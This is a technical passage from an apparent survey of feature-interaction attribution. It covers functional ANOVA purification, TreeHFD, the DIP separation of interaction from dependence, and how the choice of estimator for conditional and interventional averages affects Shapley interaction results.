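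This example also shows an error in Theorem 3.2 of the categorical paper, which states that the functions $\phi_S^{(z)}$ are hierarchically orthogonal even when combinations are missing. With $(1,1)$ missing, the sum loses its fourth term, so the pair's function averages $1-1-1=-1$ instead of 0. The method discards that function here, so the error has no effect. But if two features have three categories each and only the combination of both last categories is missing, all four interaction functions average −1, and the method keeps three of them. Its "interactions" can then contain part of the constant, so hierarchical orthogonality fails.

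Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard decomposition when combinations are missing, and call their regularised version a heuristic. The problem is common, since even a large dataset usually contains only a tiny fraction of all possible combinations.

Uniqueness can also depend on very few rows. If the correlation between two fair bits is 0.99, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on 99.5% of the data. The orthogonal decomposition still gives the whole effect to $x_1$ for the first model and to $x_2$ for the second. This is correct if we want to know which input the model uses, but it depends on the 0.5% of rows where the bits differ. If the model extrapolates badly there, the decomposition will reflect the error.

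### Purifying a fitted model

Some models already consist of main effects and interactions, but their terms may not be orthogonal. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that part of an interaction can be moved into the main effects without changing any prediction. For example, an interaction table that looks like AND can describe the same model as one that looks like OR, if the main effects are adjusted to match.

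Their algorithm, called purification, works on models that are constant within each cell of a grid, as tree models are. Each interaction is a table with one number per cell. The algorithm

1. subtracts the weighted average of each row from that row and adds it to the main effect of the row's feature;
2. does the same for the columns;
3. repeats both steps until all the averages are zero, then moves the averages of the main effects into the constant.

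Higher-order interactions go first, so that their averages pass down through the lower orders.

For the AND gate at $r=0.8$, we can start with the whole gate in the interaction table. The row for $x_1=1$ contains 0 and 1 and has a weighted average of 0.9. Subtracting it leaves −0.9 and 0.1. The columns now average −0.09 and 0.09, and subtracting these makes the row averages nonzero again, at 0.072 and −0.072. The corrections keep shrinking, and the table approaches 0.05 for matching bits and −0.45 for differing bits.

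Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass is enough when the weights are uniform. They also state a theorem that the remaining error at least halves at every step for other weights, but the example contradicts it because each correction is 0.8 times the previous one. Strong correlation therefore slows convergence. In their experiments, as in the example, most of the change happened in the first pass.

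On California housing data, the interaction between latitude and longitude in a boosted-tree model seemed to show that the most expensive property was in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this pattern by moving the effects of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas into the main effects. The researchers also reinterpreted an earlier study that had found random forests poor at detecting interactions between genetic variants. One of that study's simulations, labelled "interaction only", was an AND gate. After purification with uniform weights, it had main effects of 0.5 per variant and an interaction of only 0.25.

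Purification requires the model's terms and a probability for every cell. Lengerich and colleagues tried uniform weights, observed frequencies and a mixture of both. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, this choice changed the estimated risk curve for blood urea nitrogen. Uniform weights are easy to use, but they bring back the assumption that the features are independent.

### TreeHFD

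*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) removes the need to know the distribution. Its algorithm, TreeHFD, needs only a tree ensemble and a sample of data. For each tree, it forms a grid from all the values at which the tree splits each feature. It then fits terms that are constant within each grid cell, using least squares to make them add up to the tree's predictions and to penalise any averages that should be zero. Finally, it adds the terms from all the trees.

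By default, TreeHFD stops at pairwise interactions. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the sample size but exponentially with tree depth, so it suits boosted ensembles of shallow trees better than deep forests. In the exact version of the decomposition, orthogonality holds within each tree but only approximately for the whole ensemble, because each tree has its own grid. Cells with no data remain a problem, and TreeHFD gives them the value of a neighbouring cell.

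Bénard proves that, for each tree, the decomposition excludes the same features as the interventional average. He tested the estimates on six standard Gaussian features, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and the function

$$\sin(2\pi x_1)+x_1x_2+x_3x_4.$$

The orthogonal decomposition of $x_1x_2$ contains the main effects $0.4(x_1^2-1)$ and $0.4(x_2^2-1)$. When $x_1$ is far from zero, $x_2$ tends to have the same sign, so the product tends to be high. The interventional average gives both features a constant main effect of −0.5. Under the orthogonal decomposition, correlation cannot create interactions in an additive model, but it can still create main effects from a product.

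Bénard trained boosted trees on 5,000 points and compared the estimated terms with the exact ones. He also applied TreeSHAP with interactions:

| Mean squared error | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| TreeHFD, against the orthogonal terms | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TreeSHAP, against the orthogonal terms | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| TreeSHAP, against the interventional terms | 0.16 | 0.77 |
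| TreeSHAP, against the conditional terms | 0.73 | 0.68 |

TreeSHAP was closer to the orthogonal decomposition than to either average for most terms, although not for the main effect of $x_2$. Bénard describes this as a strong connection, but TreeSHAP was not close to any of the three. The exact interaction has a variance of only 0.45, so an error of 0.35 means that TreeSHAP estimated it poorly. TreeHFD did much better with boosted trees, but with random forests its error for the interaction of $x_3$ and $x_4$ rose to 0.29.

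On nine public datasets, TreeHFD's terms left between 0.1% and 3% of the variance in the boosted trees' output unexplained. Where Bénard could measure it, the largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects was 0.003 to 0.07 for TreeHFD and 0.13 to 0.9 for TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP's terms also varied more between neighbouring inputs. These results show that TreeHFD achieves the intended orthogonality, but not that it helps users understand models better.

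### Continuous features

*Generalized Functional ANOVA*, a theory paper from May 2026, extends the explicit basis to continuous features. It replaces the parity functions with products of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of uncorrelated polynomials on an interval, and divides each product by the marginal density of its features. The features must lie in a bounded box, and their joint density must stay between two positive constants throughout the box. Gaussian features don't meet these requirements, although other results cover some unbounded distributions.

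The paper also describes an estimator that works for any model. It needs only a data sample and the model's outputs, because it estimates the marginal densities itself. On six datasets, expansions of order one or two reproduced 85% to 100% of the variance in the outputs of boosted trees, neural networks and two kinds of additive model. The researchers call the estimator a proof of concept and leave the study of its convergence to later work.

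The central theorem states that the functions form a Riesz basis. This means that every model with finite variance has unique coefficients $a$, and that two positive constants limit how far the size of the coefficients can differ from the size of the function:

$$C_{\min}\sum a^2\le\mathbb{E}[f(X)^2]\le C_{\max}\sum a^2.$$

If $C_{\min}$ is close to zero, two models can be almost identical on the data and still have very different terms. The basis for two fair bits satisfies the same kind of inequality, with $C_{\min}=1-r$ when $r$ is positive. At $r=0.99$, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a mean squared difference of 0.005, but the squared differences between their coefficients add up to 0.5, a hundred times as much.

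## Telling interaction in the model from redundancy in the data

Researchers often want one interaction score for a whole dataset, not a separate term for each prediction. To get it, they turn the averages from the earlier sections into a game about the data. Let $F_S(x)$ be the model's average output at input $x$ when we keep the features in $S$, under either average. Fumagalli and colleagues define two such games:

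- the variance game, $v(S)=\mathrm{Var}(F_S(X))$, which measures how much the output varies with the kept features;
- the loss game, $v(S)=-\mathbb{E}[\ell(F_S(X),Y)]$, which measures how well the kept features predict a target $Y$ under a loss $\ell$.

When features are independent, the Möbius coefficient of a set in the variance game is the variance of the set's functional ANOVA term, so it can't be negative. For an additive model, every interaction is zero. When features are correlated, neither property is guaranteed, even under the interventional average.

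### An additive model with a nonzero score

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, with a correlation of 0.8, and let $f=s_1+s_2$. The output has a variance of $1+1+2\times0.8=3.6$. If we keep only $s_1$, the interventional average is $s_1$, with a variance of 1, while the conditional average is $1.8s_1$, with a variance of 3.24. The pairwise coefficients in the variance game are therefore

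$$3.6-1-1=+1.6\quad\text{(interventional)},\qquad 3.6-3.24-3.24=-2.88\quad\text{(conditional)}.$$

The positive score is the more surprising one, because the interventional interaction is zero at every single input, as for any additive model. It appears only when we take variances. The variance of a sum includes the covariances between its terms, and the Möbius formula assigns each covariance to the union of the two sets involved. For a pair,

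$$m(12)=\mathrm{Var}(f_{12})+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_1,f_2)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_1,f_{12})+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_2,f_{12}).$$

Theorem 3 of Fumagalli and colleagues proves the general formula for conditional terms. The algebra only requires that $F_S$ be the sum of its terms, so it works for interventional terms too. In this example, the interventional terms are $s_1$, $s_2$ and 0, and the conditional ones are $1.8s_1$, $1.8s_2$ and $-0.8(s_1+s_2)$:

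| Part of the pairwise score | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the interaction | 0 | 2.304 |
| Covariance of the main effects, doubled | 1.6 | 5.184 |
| Covariance of $f_1$ with the interaction, doubled | 0 | −5.184 |
| Covariance of $f_2$ with the interaction, doubled | 0 | −5.184 |
| Total | 1.6 | −2.88 |

The score also depends on the choice of game. Suppose the target is the model's own output and the loss is squared error. With no features, the error is 3.6. Keeping one feature lowers it to 1 under the interventional average, a reduction of 2.6, and keeping both lowers it to zero. The pairwise score is $3.6-2.6-2.6=-1.6$, the negative of the score in the variance game. For every additive model of two features, the interventional score is twice the covariance of the main effects in the variance game and the negative of that in the loss game. Under the conditional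 average, both games give −2.88, because the reduction in squared error equals the variance that the kept features explain.

One way to avoid the covariances is to measure the variance of the interaction term alone. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic does this with interventional averages, then divides by the variance of the two features' joint effect. The statistic is zero for $s_1+s_2$. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) points out that it is sensitive to the size of the main effects. For two independent features, it is $\tfrac13$ for $s_1+s_2+s_1s_2$ but only $\tfrac1{19}$ for $3s_1+3s_2+s_1s_2$, although the interaction is the same. The statistic also can't indicate redundancy, because it is never negative.

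### Synergy and redundancy as signs

*InstaSHAP* uses conditional averages and counts a set of features as interacting if its term has a positive variance. The interaction is a synergy if the term's covariance with the model's output is positive, and a redundancy if it is negative.

Under the conditional average, this covariance equals the variance-game score. Because $F_S$ is the best prediction of $f$ from the features in $S$, $\mathrm{Cov}(f,F_S)=\mathrm{Var}(F_S)$, and taking alternating sums of both sides gives $\mathrm{Cov}(f,f_S)=m(S)$. The covariance for $s_1+s_2$ is therefore −2.88, which correctly indicates redundancy. Under the interventional average it would be zero, since the term itself is zero.

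A single signed number can't describe a pair that has both synergy and redundancy. For the AND gate on two fair bits with correlation $r$, the covariance is

$$\frac{(1+r)(1-3r)}{16}.$$

At $r=\tfrac13$ it is zero. The interaction term is still nonzero at some inputs, as shown earlier, so an interaction exists by *InstaSHAP*'s definition, but it is neither a synergy nor a redundancy. *InstaSHAP* acknowledges that these covariances conflate the two effects.

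### The DIP decomposition

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, separate the effects with a method called DIP. It splits the features into two groups, $A$ and $B$, and measures how much of the variance of a target $Y$ each group explains: $v(A)=\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_A])$. The quantity to explain is the cooperative impact,

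$$\Psi=v(A\cup B)-v(A)-v(B),$$

which for two features is the conditional pairwise score above.

The next step is to find the best approximation of the form $g=g_A(X_A)+g_B(X_B)$ to the ideal predictor $f^*=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$. Here $g$ can contain any interaction within a group but none between the groups. The remainder, $h=f^*-g$, is the pure interaction. König and colleagues prove that $h$ averages to zero given $X_A$ and given $X_B$, so for two features it equals the interaction that purification produces.

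Because $h$ is uncorrelated with both parts of $g$, the variances separate:

$$\Psi=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(h)}_{\text{interaction surplus}}-\Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_A\mid X_B])+\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_B\mid X_A])}_{\text{cross-predictability}}+\underbrace{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_A,g_B)}_{\text{covariance}}\Big].$$

The term in brackets is the contribution of dependence. Cross-predictability is how much of each group's effect the other group can predict. The covariance has a minus sign because $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ each include it, while $v(A\cup B)$ includes it once.

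König and colleagues illustrate the formula with exam scores and yes-or-no features, each true for half the students. In their first case, doing homework and studying for at least ten hours add 4 points each, and the two features match for 75% of students. In the second, homework adds 4 points and attending a review session adds 2, but the features match for only 25% of students. The third case has the same features as the first, but students get 7 points if they do either activity and −1 otherwise. The table adds the two models from above:

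| Example | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | Both | Interaction surplus | Cross-predictability | Covariance | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1+s_2$, correlation 0.8 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.6 | −2.88 |
| AND, correlation $\tfrac13$ | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Homework and study | 9 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −6 |
| Homework and review session | 2.25 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.25 | −2 | 0.75 |
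| Either activity | 9 | 9 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −3 |

The interaction surplus is zero for all three additive models, which restores the guarantee that the variance game lacked. For AND, the surplus and the dependence are both 0.056, so they cancel.

Dependence can also make a score positive, as in the review session example. Students who attend tend not to have done their homework, and the points they lose for this exactly offset the two they gain by attending. Attendance alone therefore predicts nothing, but it becomes useful once we know who did the homework. By *InstaSHAP*'s definition this is a synergy, even though the model is additive. Statisticians call the effect "suppression" or "enhancement".

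No formula based only on $v$ could make the same separation. König and colleagues compare $Y=X_1+X_2$, with independent Gaussian features, to $Y=X_1+X_2+\sqrt6\,X_1X_2$, with a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half the variance and together they explain all of it. The first has no interaction surplus and no dependence, while in the second the surplus is 26% of the variance and dependence subtracts the same amount. Knowing the correlation as well doesn't help. In three other examples, all with a correlation of 0.5, one feature alone explains 70% of the variance and the other 30%, but the paper's formulas give interaction surpluses of zero, about 10% and about 27% of the variance.

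A strong correlation does not always produce a dependence term either. Suppose two features are two-digit numbers with the same first digit and independent last digits, and the target is the sum of the last digits. The features are strongly correlated, but their shared first digit is irrelevant to the target, so cross-predictability and covariance are both zero.

### Uniqueness and estimation

König and colleagues prove that $g_A$ and $g_B$ are unique up to a constant in three cases. In the first, the data are discrete and every combination of the two groups' values is possible. In the other two, the density is positive everywhere and the functions either are continuous or take finitely many values.

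Only the split between cross-predictability and covariance needs these conditions. The best approximation $g$ as a whole, the interaction surplus and the total for dependence are unique whenever $g$ exists. For example, if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are always equal, any division of the effect between them fits the data, as with the identical bits in the previous section. Cross-predictability and covariance depend on the division, but their sum is always 4.

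To estimate the parts from data, one

1. fits a full model, a model with only group $A$ and a model with only group $B$;
2. fits an additive model of the two groups, $g_A+g_B$;
3. takes the difference in explained variance between the full and additive models, on test data, as the interaction surplus;
4. computes the cooperative impact from the first three models and subtracts it from the surplus to get the total for dependence.

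The covariance of the fitted $g_A$ and $g_B$ then gives the last split. This takes three fits beyond the full model, regardless of the number of features. A full model that misses an interaction will lower the estimated surplus, and an additive model that fits poorly will raise it.

DIP describes the data, not a particular model. To study a model, one can use its output as the target $Y$. A surplus of zero then means that the model is additive on realistic inputs, but its features may still interact on other inputs. For example, if the bits are always equal in the data, AND is additive on the inputs that occur but not across all possible inputs.

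### Wine quality

König and colleagues used DIP to explain leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) scores, which measure how much predictive power a model loses when refitted without one feature. The score is $v(j)+\Psi$, where $\Psi$ is the cooperative impact of feature $j$ and all the others. They analysed 6,496 wines with explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model that can include chosen interactions, and averaged the results over ten train-test splits.

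Citric acidity had a LOCO score near zero, although it was one of the best predictors on its own. Dependence cancelled its contribution, much of which was shared with volatile acidity. Residual sugar had one of the highest scores but predicted little alone. Its score came mainly from dependence, as with the review session. Sugar and density had a correlation of 0.55 but opposite relationships with quality. The correlation between sugar and quality was −0.03 overall, but averaged 0.17 among wines of similar density. This reversal is good evidence of suppression because it is visible in the data without any model.

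The interaction surplus also depends on which other features are available. It was larger when König and colleagues paired residual sugar with one other feature than when they paired it with all the others. They explain that the additional features can predict what otherwise requires an interaction.

They also applied DIP to SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide predictive power among the features. SAGE averages the gain from adding a feature to many sets of other features, and DIP splits each gain before averaging. This took about an hour and a half per dataset, compared with ten minutes for LOCO.

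### Later measures

*iLOCO* (2025) extends LOCO to pairs of features. It adds the losses in accuracy from removing each feature separately and subtracts the loss from removing both. The paper shows that this score isolates the pairwise term if the functional ANOVA terms are orthogonal. In its simulations, the score identified the interacting pair more often than existing methods did. Correlation between features breaks the orthogonality assumption. For $s_1+s_2$ with squared loss, removing either feature alone increases the loss by 0.36 and removing both increases it by 3.6, so the score is $0.36+0.36-3.6=-2.88$, the same as the conditional pairwise score.

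*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) objects that LOCO can give little or no importance to features that carry a strong but shared signal. It transforms the features into independent ones before scoring them, which removes the dependence term. However, the scores then depend on the transformation. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ were standard Gaussian with the same correlation of 0.8. Keeping $s_1$ and replacing $s_2$ with the part that $s_1$ doesn't predict would give scores of 3.24 and 0.36, while starting from $s_2$ would reverse them.

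*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) replaces the single score with three numbers per feature. They come from the feature's gain, meaning the reduction in loss when it joins a set of other features:

- unique: the smallest gain over all sets;
- redundant: the gain when the feature is alone, minus the smallest gain;
- synergistic: the largest gain, minus the gain when the feature is alone.

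A feature can thus be redundant with some features and synergistic with others, which a signed average would hide. For $s_1+s_2$ and conditional averages, each feature has a unique part of 0.36, a redundant part of 2.88 and no synergy, as one would hope. But the review session has a synergistic part of 0.75 even though the model is additive, and 2 under the interventional average. For AND at $r=\tfrac13$, the redundant and synergistic parts are both zero. These measures use only the values of $v$, so with two features they can't separate interaction from dependence the way DIP does.

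### Latitude and longitude in California

Fumagalli and colleagues applied the variance game to a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) trained on California house prices. Using interventional averages, they found large main effects for latitude and longitude and a negative pairwise term, which they interpreted as redundancy between the two features.

The example of $s_1+s_2$ casts doubt on this interpretation. Its two features overlap heavily and push the output in the same direction, yet their interventional score is positive. The formula above gives a negative score only when the covariance between the two main effects, or between a main effect and the interaction, is negative.

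The shape of California suggests how the main effects could have a negative covariance. The coast runs from north-west to south-east, so places further north tend to be further west. Going north at a fixed longitude usually means going inland, and so does going east at a fixed latitude. If the model predicts lower prices inland, each main effect falls as its coordinate rises. Because latitude and longitude are negatively correlated, one main effect tends to be high where the other is low.

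A simple additive model shows the result. Let $n$ and $e$ be standardised positions to the north and east with a correlation of −0.9, and let $f=-n-e$. The variance of $f$ is 0.2, and the pairwise scores are

$$0.2-1-1=-1.8\quad\text{(interventional)},\qquad 0.2-0.01-0.01=+0.18\quad\text{(conditional)}.$$

Each coordinate alone explains only 5% of the variance, but together they explain all of it. This is the opposite of redundancy, even though the interventional score is strongly negative. The real model may also have a large interaction, so its negative term could come partly from covariances with that interaction.

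König and colleagues' results for 20,433 California districts also count against redundancy. Latitude and longitude had the highest LOCO scores, whereas a feature that others can replace should score close to zero. DIP attributed most of both scores to interactions, which makes sense because only the two coordinates together identify a location. Ocean proximity and income fitted the pattern of redundancy much better, since each predicted well alone but had a low LOCO score.

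The comparison is inconclusive because König and colleagues used a different model and compared each coordinate with all the other features, not just the other coordinate. A direct test would compute the four parts of the latitude–longitude term for the XGBoost model and apply DIP to that model's output using only those two features.

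## Estimating the averages

The worked examples so far used exact values of $v(S)$. With a real model, one has to estimate these values from data, and the estimates can contain interactions that are absent from the exact values or miss ones that are present.

### Substituting background rows

Software estimates an interventional average by replacing the removed features with values from each row of a background sample. This takes one model call for each combination of row and set of kept features. With ten features and 100 rows, evaluating all 1,024 sets takes 102,400 model calls per prediction. The main effects and pairwise Möbius coefficients need only 56 of those sets, but Shapley values and the folded indices use all of them.

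The mean squared sampling error is typically inversely proportional to the number of background rows, as Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) note in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, so halving the typical error takes four times as many rows. In the AND gate at $(1,1)$, only the baseline $(0,0)$ produces an interaction, so the estimated interaction is the share of background rows equal to $(0,0)$. At $r=0.8$ the true share is 0.45, and the typical error is 0.05 with 100 rows and 0.016 with 1,000. The SHAP documentation at the time recommended 100 to 1,000 rows for tree models.

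The choice of rows can matter far more than their number. If the background contains only rows with $x_1=0$, 90% of them are $(0,0)$ and the interaction is about 0.9. If it contains only rows with $x_1=1$, the interaction is exactly zero. Adding more rows of the same kind would not bring either value to 0.45, because each sample represents a different reference distribution. Someone might choose such a sample on purpose, for example to compare a rejected loan applicant with approved ones.

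It also matters whether the software uses the same rows for every set. If it does, the estimate is an exact mean of single-baseline games. An additive model has no interaction in any of these games, so sampling error can't create one. This no longer holds if the software draws new rows for each set. For the additive model $s_1+s_2$ from the previous section, with 100 new rows per set, the estimated interaction would typically be off by 0.24 from its true value of zero.

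Tree ensembles allow a shortcut because each tree depends only on the features it splits on. Filom and colleagues use this for CatBoost, a boosting library whose trees apply the same split at every node of a level, so a tree of depth six involves at most six features. Their algorithm calculates the interventional Shapley values for every leaf in advance from the proportions of training rows that the model already stores, so the whole training set serves as the background. With 20,000 training rows, the typical error would be a tenth of that from a background of 200.

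### Estimating the conditional average

The conditional average is harder to estimate because few rows, if any, match the kept values exactly. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods into those that sample the removed features and average the model's outputs, and those that predict the average directly by regression.

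The simplest sampling method assumes that the features have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The removed features are then also Gaussian given the kept ones, with mean

$$\mu_{-S}+\Sigma_{-S,S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S)$$

and a covariance that also has a formula. A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption. It converts each feature to a Gaussian scale by its rank, samples there, and converts the results back. Each feature keeps its own distribution, and only the dependence between features has to be Gaussian.

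Nearest-neighbour methods make no such assumption. They give each row a weight that decreases with its distance from the kept values, and take the values of the removed features from the rows with the largest weights. With many kept features, there may be few close rows, and widening the neighbourhood moves the estimate towards the interventional average. For the AND gate at $(1,1)$, suppose 56% of the weight falls on true matches and 44% is spread over the whole sample. The estimates of $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ are then both about 0.725, compared with 0.9 under exact conditioning and 0.5 under intervention. The estimated interaction is almost zero, although it is −0.35 under exact conditioning and 0.45 under intervention.

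Generative methods learn how to fill in the removed features. Conditional inference trees, for example, sort rows into groups by their kept values and draw replacements from the group that contains $x$. Each set $S$ needs its own tree. VAEAC, a type of variational autoencoder, covers every set with one neural network because it is trained to reconstruct a different selection of hidden features each time.

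The regression methods work because the conditional mean is the prediction with the smallest squared error. A regression that predicts $f(X)$ from $X_S$ alone therefore estimates $v(S)$ by its prediction at $x_S$. One can fit a separate regression for each set, or train one surrogate on masked inputs for all sets. Olsen and colleagues' surrogates replace removed values with zeros and add an indicator for each feature to distinguish removed values from real zeros. Each training row appears once for every set, so 1,000 rows become 254,000 with eight features and 65.5 million with 16.

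### Comparing the estimators

Olsen and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with eight Gaussian features. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and it declined for features further apart. Each experiment used 1,000 training rows and explained 250 predictions. The models ranged from linear models to models with non-linear pairwise interactions. The researchers knew the true conditional distributions, so they could calculate the error in each Shapley value.

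On Gaussian data with correlated features, the Gaussian and copula methods were usually the most accurate, as expected. Separate regressions improved relative to the other methods as correlation rose, while row substitution was often the worst at high correlation. With skewed, heavy-tailed features, the Gaussian method lost its advantage, and VAEAC was generally second only to a method that assumed the correct distribution.

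Regressions were the fastest of the accurate methods. In one experiment, the Gaussian method needed nearly 16 million model calls and 37 minutes of processor time. Projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions of weighted sums of features, took under two minutes, including training.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, extended the comparison to TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and makes predictions without further training, which makes a separate regression for every set practical. On the simulated data, it was the most accurate regression method, but the Gaussian and copula methods still did better.

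Real data have no known conditional distribution, so both studies measured the mean squared difference between the model's output $f(x)$ and the estimated $v(S)$. Lower is better:

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Red wine, 11 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row substitution (interventional) | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
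| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| Conditional inference trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Separate TabPFN regressions (version 2) | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.144 |

Even a perfect estimate would have a positive score, because the kept features don't fully determine the output, so only differences between scores are informative. For abalone, whose measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, the gap between row substitution and TabPFN is about 7.5. The interventional and conditional values of $v(S)$ must therefore differ by at least 2.7 in a typical case, on the scale of the predicted age. Row substitution estimates a different average, so this gap isn't a failure of the method.

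No estimator was best in every case. Random forests gave the most accurate averages for the wine model, which was also a random forest. Olsen and colleagues recommend choosing a regression method of the same form as the model. On census data with 14 features, separate boosted trees (CatBoost) scored 0.026 but took 35 days of processor time. The fastest version of TabPFN scored 0.029 in about 11 hours. The times aren't directly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor.

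### How errors grow with order

Both studies judged the methods by Shapley values or by $v(S)$, but the same errors can have a much larger effect on interactions. As noted in the discussion of SPEX, a Möbius coefficient of order $s$ adds up $2^s$ errors. If these are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total has standard deviation $2^{s/2}\sigma$. Shapley values and the Shapley interaction index average over many sets, which reduces the error. With eight features and $\sigma=0.05$, the results are:

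| Quantity | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.014 |
| Shapley interaction index of a pair | 0.023 |
| Möbius coefficient of a pair | 0.10 |
| Möbius coefficient of order 4 | 0.20 |

An estimator accurate enough for Shapley values may therefore be too noisy for pairwise Möbius coefficients, whose errors here are about seven times as large.

Averaging doesn't necessarily remove systematic errors. Let $f=x_1^2$, with two independent standard Gaussian features, and suppose that we estimate $v(S)$ by linear regression. Since $x_1$ is uncorrelated with its own square, the best line is flat, and the estimates of $v(\emptyset)$, $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ are all 1. But $v(12)=f(x)$ is known exactly. At $x_1=2$ it is 4, which gives

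$$\hat m(1)=0,\qquad \hat m(2)=0,\qquad \hat m(12)=4-1-1+1=3.$$

The correct answer is a main effect of 3 for $x_1$ and no interaction. The regression missed the curve, and because the full set's value was exact, the missing part appeared as a false interaction with an unused feature. More data would not help. Olsen and colleagues' simulations suggest the same weakness. Separate linear regressions were the best method for a linear model with correlated features, but performed poorly once the model included two products.

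A wrong assumption can also hide an interaction. Let $f=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is standard Gaussian and $x_2$ equals $x_1^2-1$ plus independent, symmetric, zero-mean noise. The features are dependent but uncorrelated, so the Gaussian method treats them as independent and gives an interaction of zero. The exact conditional interaction is $1-x_1^2$, which equals −3 at $x_1=2$.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

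The interventional version of TreeSHAP replaces the values of removed features with values from background rows. The path-dependent version needs no background sample because it uses the training-row counts stored in the tree. At a split on a kept feature, it follows the branch that $x$ takes. At a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training rows that went each way.

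Its designers meant this procedure to approximate the conditional average, but the weights depend on the order of the splits. The AND gate at $r=0.8$ shows the problem. Suppose the tree first tests $x_1$ and, if it is 1, tests $x_2$. If we keep $x_1=1$ and remove $x_2$, the algorithm reaches the second split, where 90% of the training rows have $x_2=1$, so $v(1)=0.9$. If we keep $x_2=1$ and remove $x_1$, it averages the two branches of the first split equally, so $v(2)=0.5$. The first value is conditional and the second is interventional. A tree that tests $x_2$ first reverses them:

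| Rule, at $(1,1)$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $m(12)$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.35 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Path-dependent, $x_1$ tested first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Path-dependent, $x_2$ tested first | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

Both trees compute the same function, and the two first splits are equally good, so a training algorithm could choose either. Yet each tree ranks a different feature first. The third row matches the result of the causal method discussed earlier when $X_1$ causes $X_2$, but here the asymmetry comes only from the order of the splits.

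Filom and colleagues give a similar example with two continuous features. Their two trees divide a square into the same three regions, return the same value in each, and have very similar impurity, the measure that trees are trained to reduce. The interventional Shapley values are identical for both trees, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first in each tree for a substantial part of the data. They also show that the discrepancy persists in very large datasets because the algorithm estimates neither average, although its result matches the interventional average if the features are independent.

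The structure of the trees can determine whether an additive model has an interaction. For the model $x_1+x_2$ on the same two bits, an ensemble with one tree for each feature produces no interaction. A single tree that tests $x_1$ and then $x_2$ gives $v(\emptyset)=1$, $v(1)=1.9$, $v(2)=1.5$ and $v(12)=2$, so the interaction is −0.4. Before interpreting path-dependent interactions, it is worth retraining the model with different random seeds to check whether they persist.

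### Software settings

In the SHAP package, the `feature_perturbation` setting selects the version of TreeSHAP. Filom and colleagues reported in 2023 that "interventional" was the default and "tree_path_dependent" the alternative. Defaults can change between releases, and a separate function for interaction values may not follow the default for Shapley values. Users therefore need to check that function's documentation for their installed version.

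*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, the introductory page for another package, shapiq, explains how to set the maximum order but doesn't specify which average it uses. Its example is a house near San Francisco with a predicted price of $454,000. In the order-2 explanation, latitude's separate contribution disappears and an interaction with longitude appears, so the page concludes that latitude matters only in combination with longitude. But the two coordinates are correlated, as noted earlier, so the division between main effects and interaction can depend on the average, and the example is harder to interpret without knowing which one was used.

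### Replacing words and image patches

Explanations of text and images often use a single baseline. They replace a word with a mask token or delete it, or paint an image patch grey. These choices can produce quite different inputs. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. A mask token marks the gap, and the model's response depends on whether its training data included such tokens.

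Infilling by a generative model is closer to the conditional average. Given "The film was ___ good", a language model might fill the blank with "very" or "really". Averaging the classifier's output over many such infills approximates the conditional average if the language model matches the texts of interest. As with tabular data, the kept words provide information about the removed ones, so infilling can introduce interactions that reflect redundancy between words.

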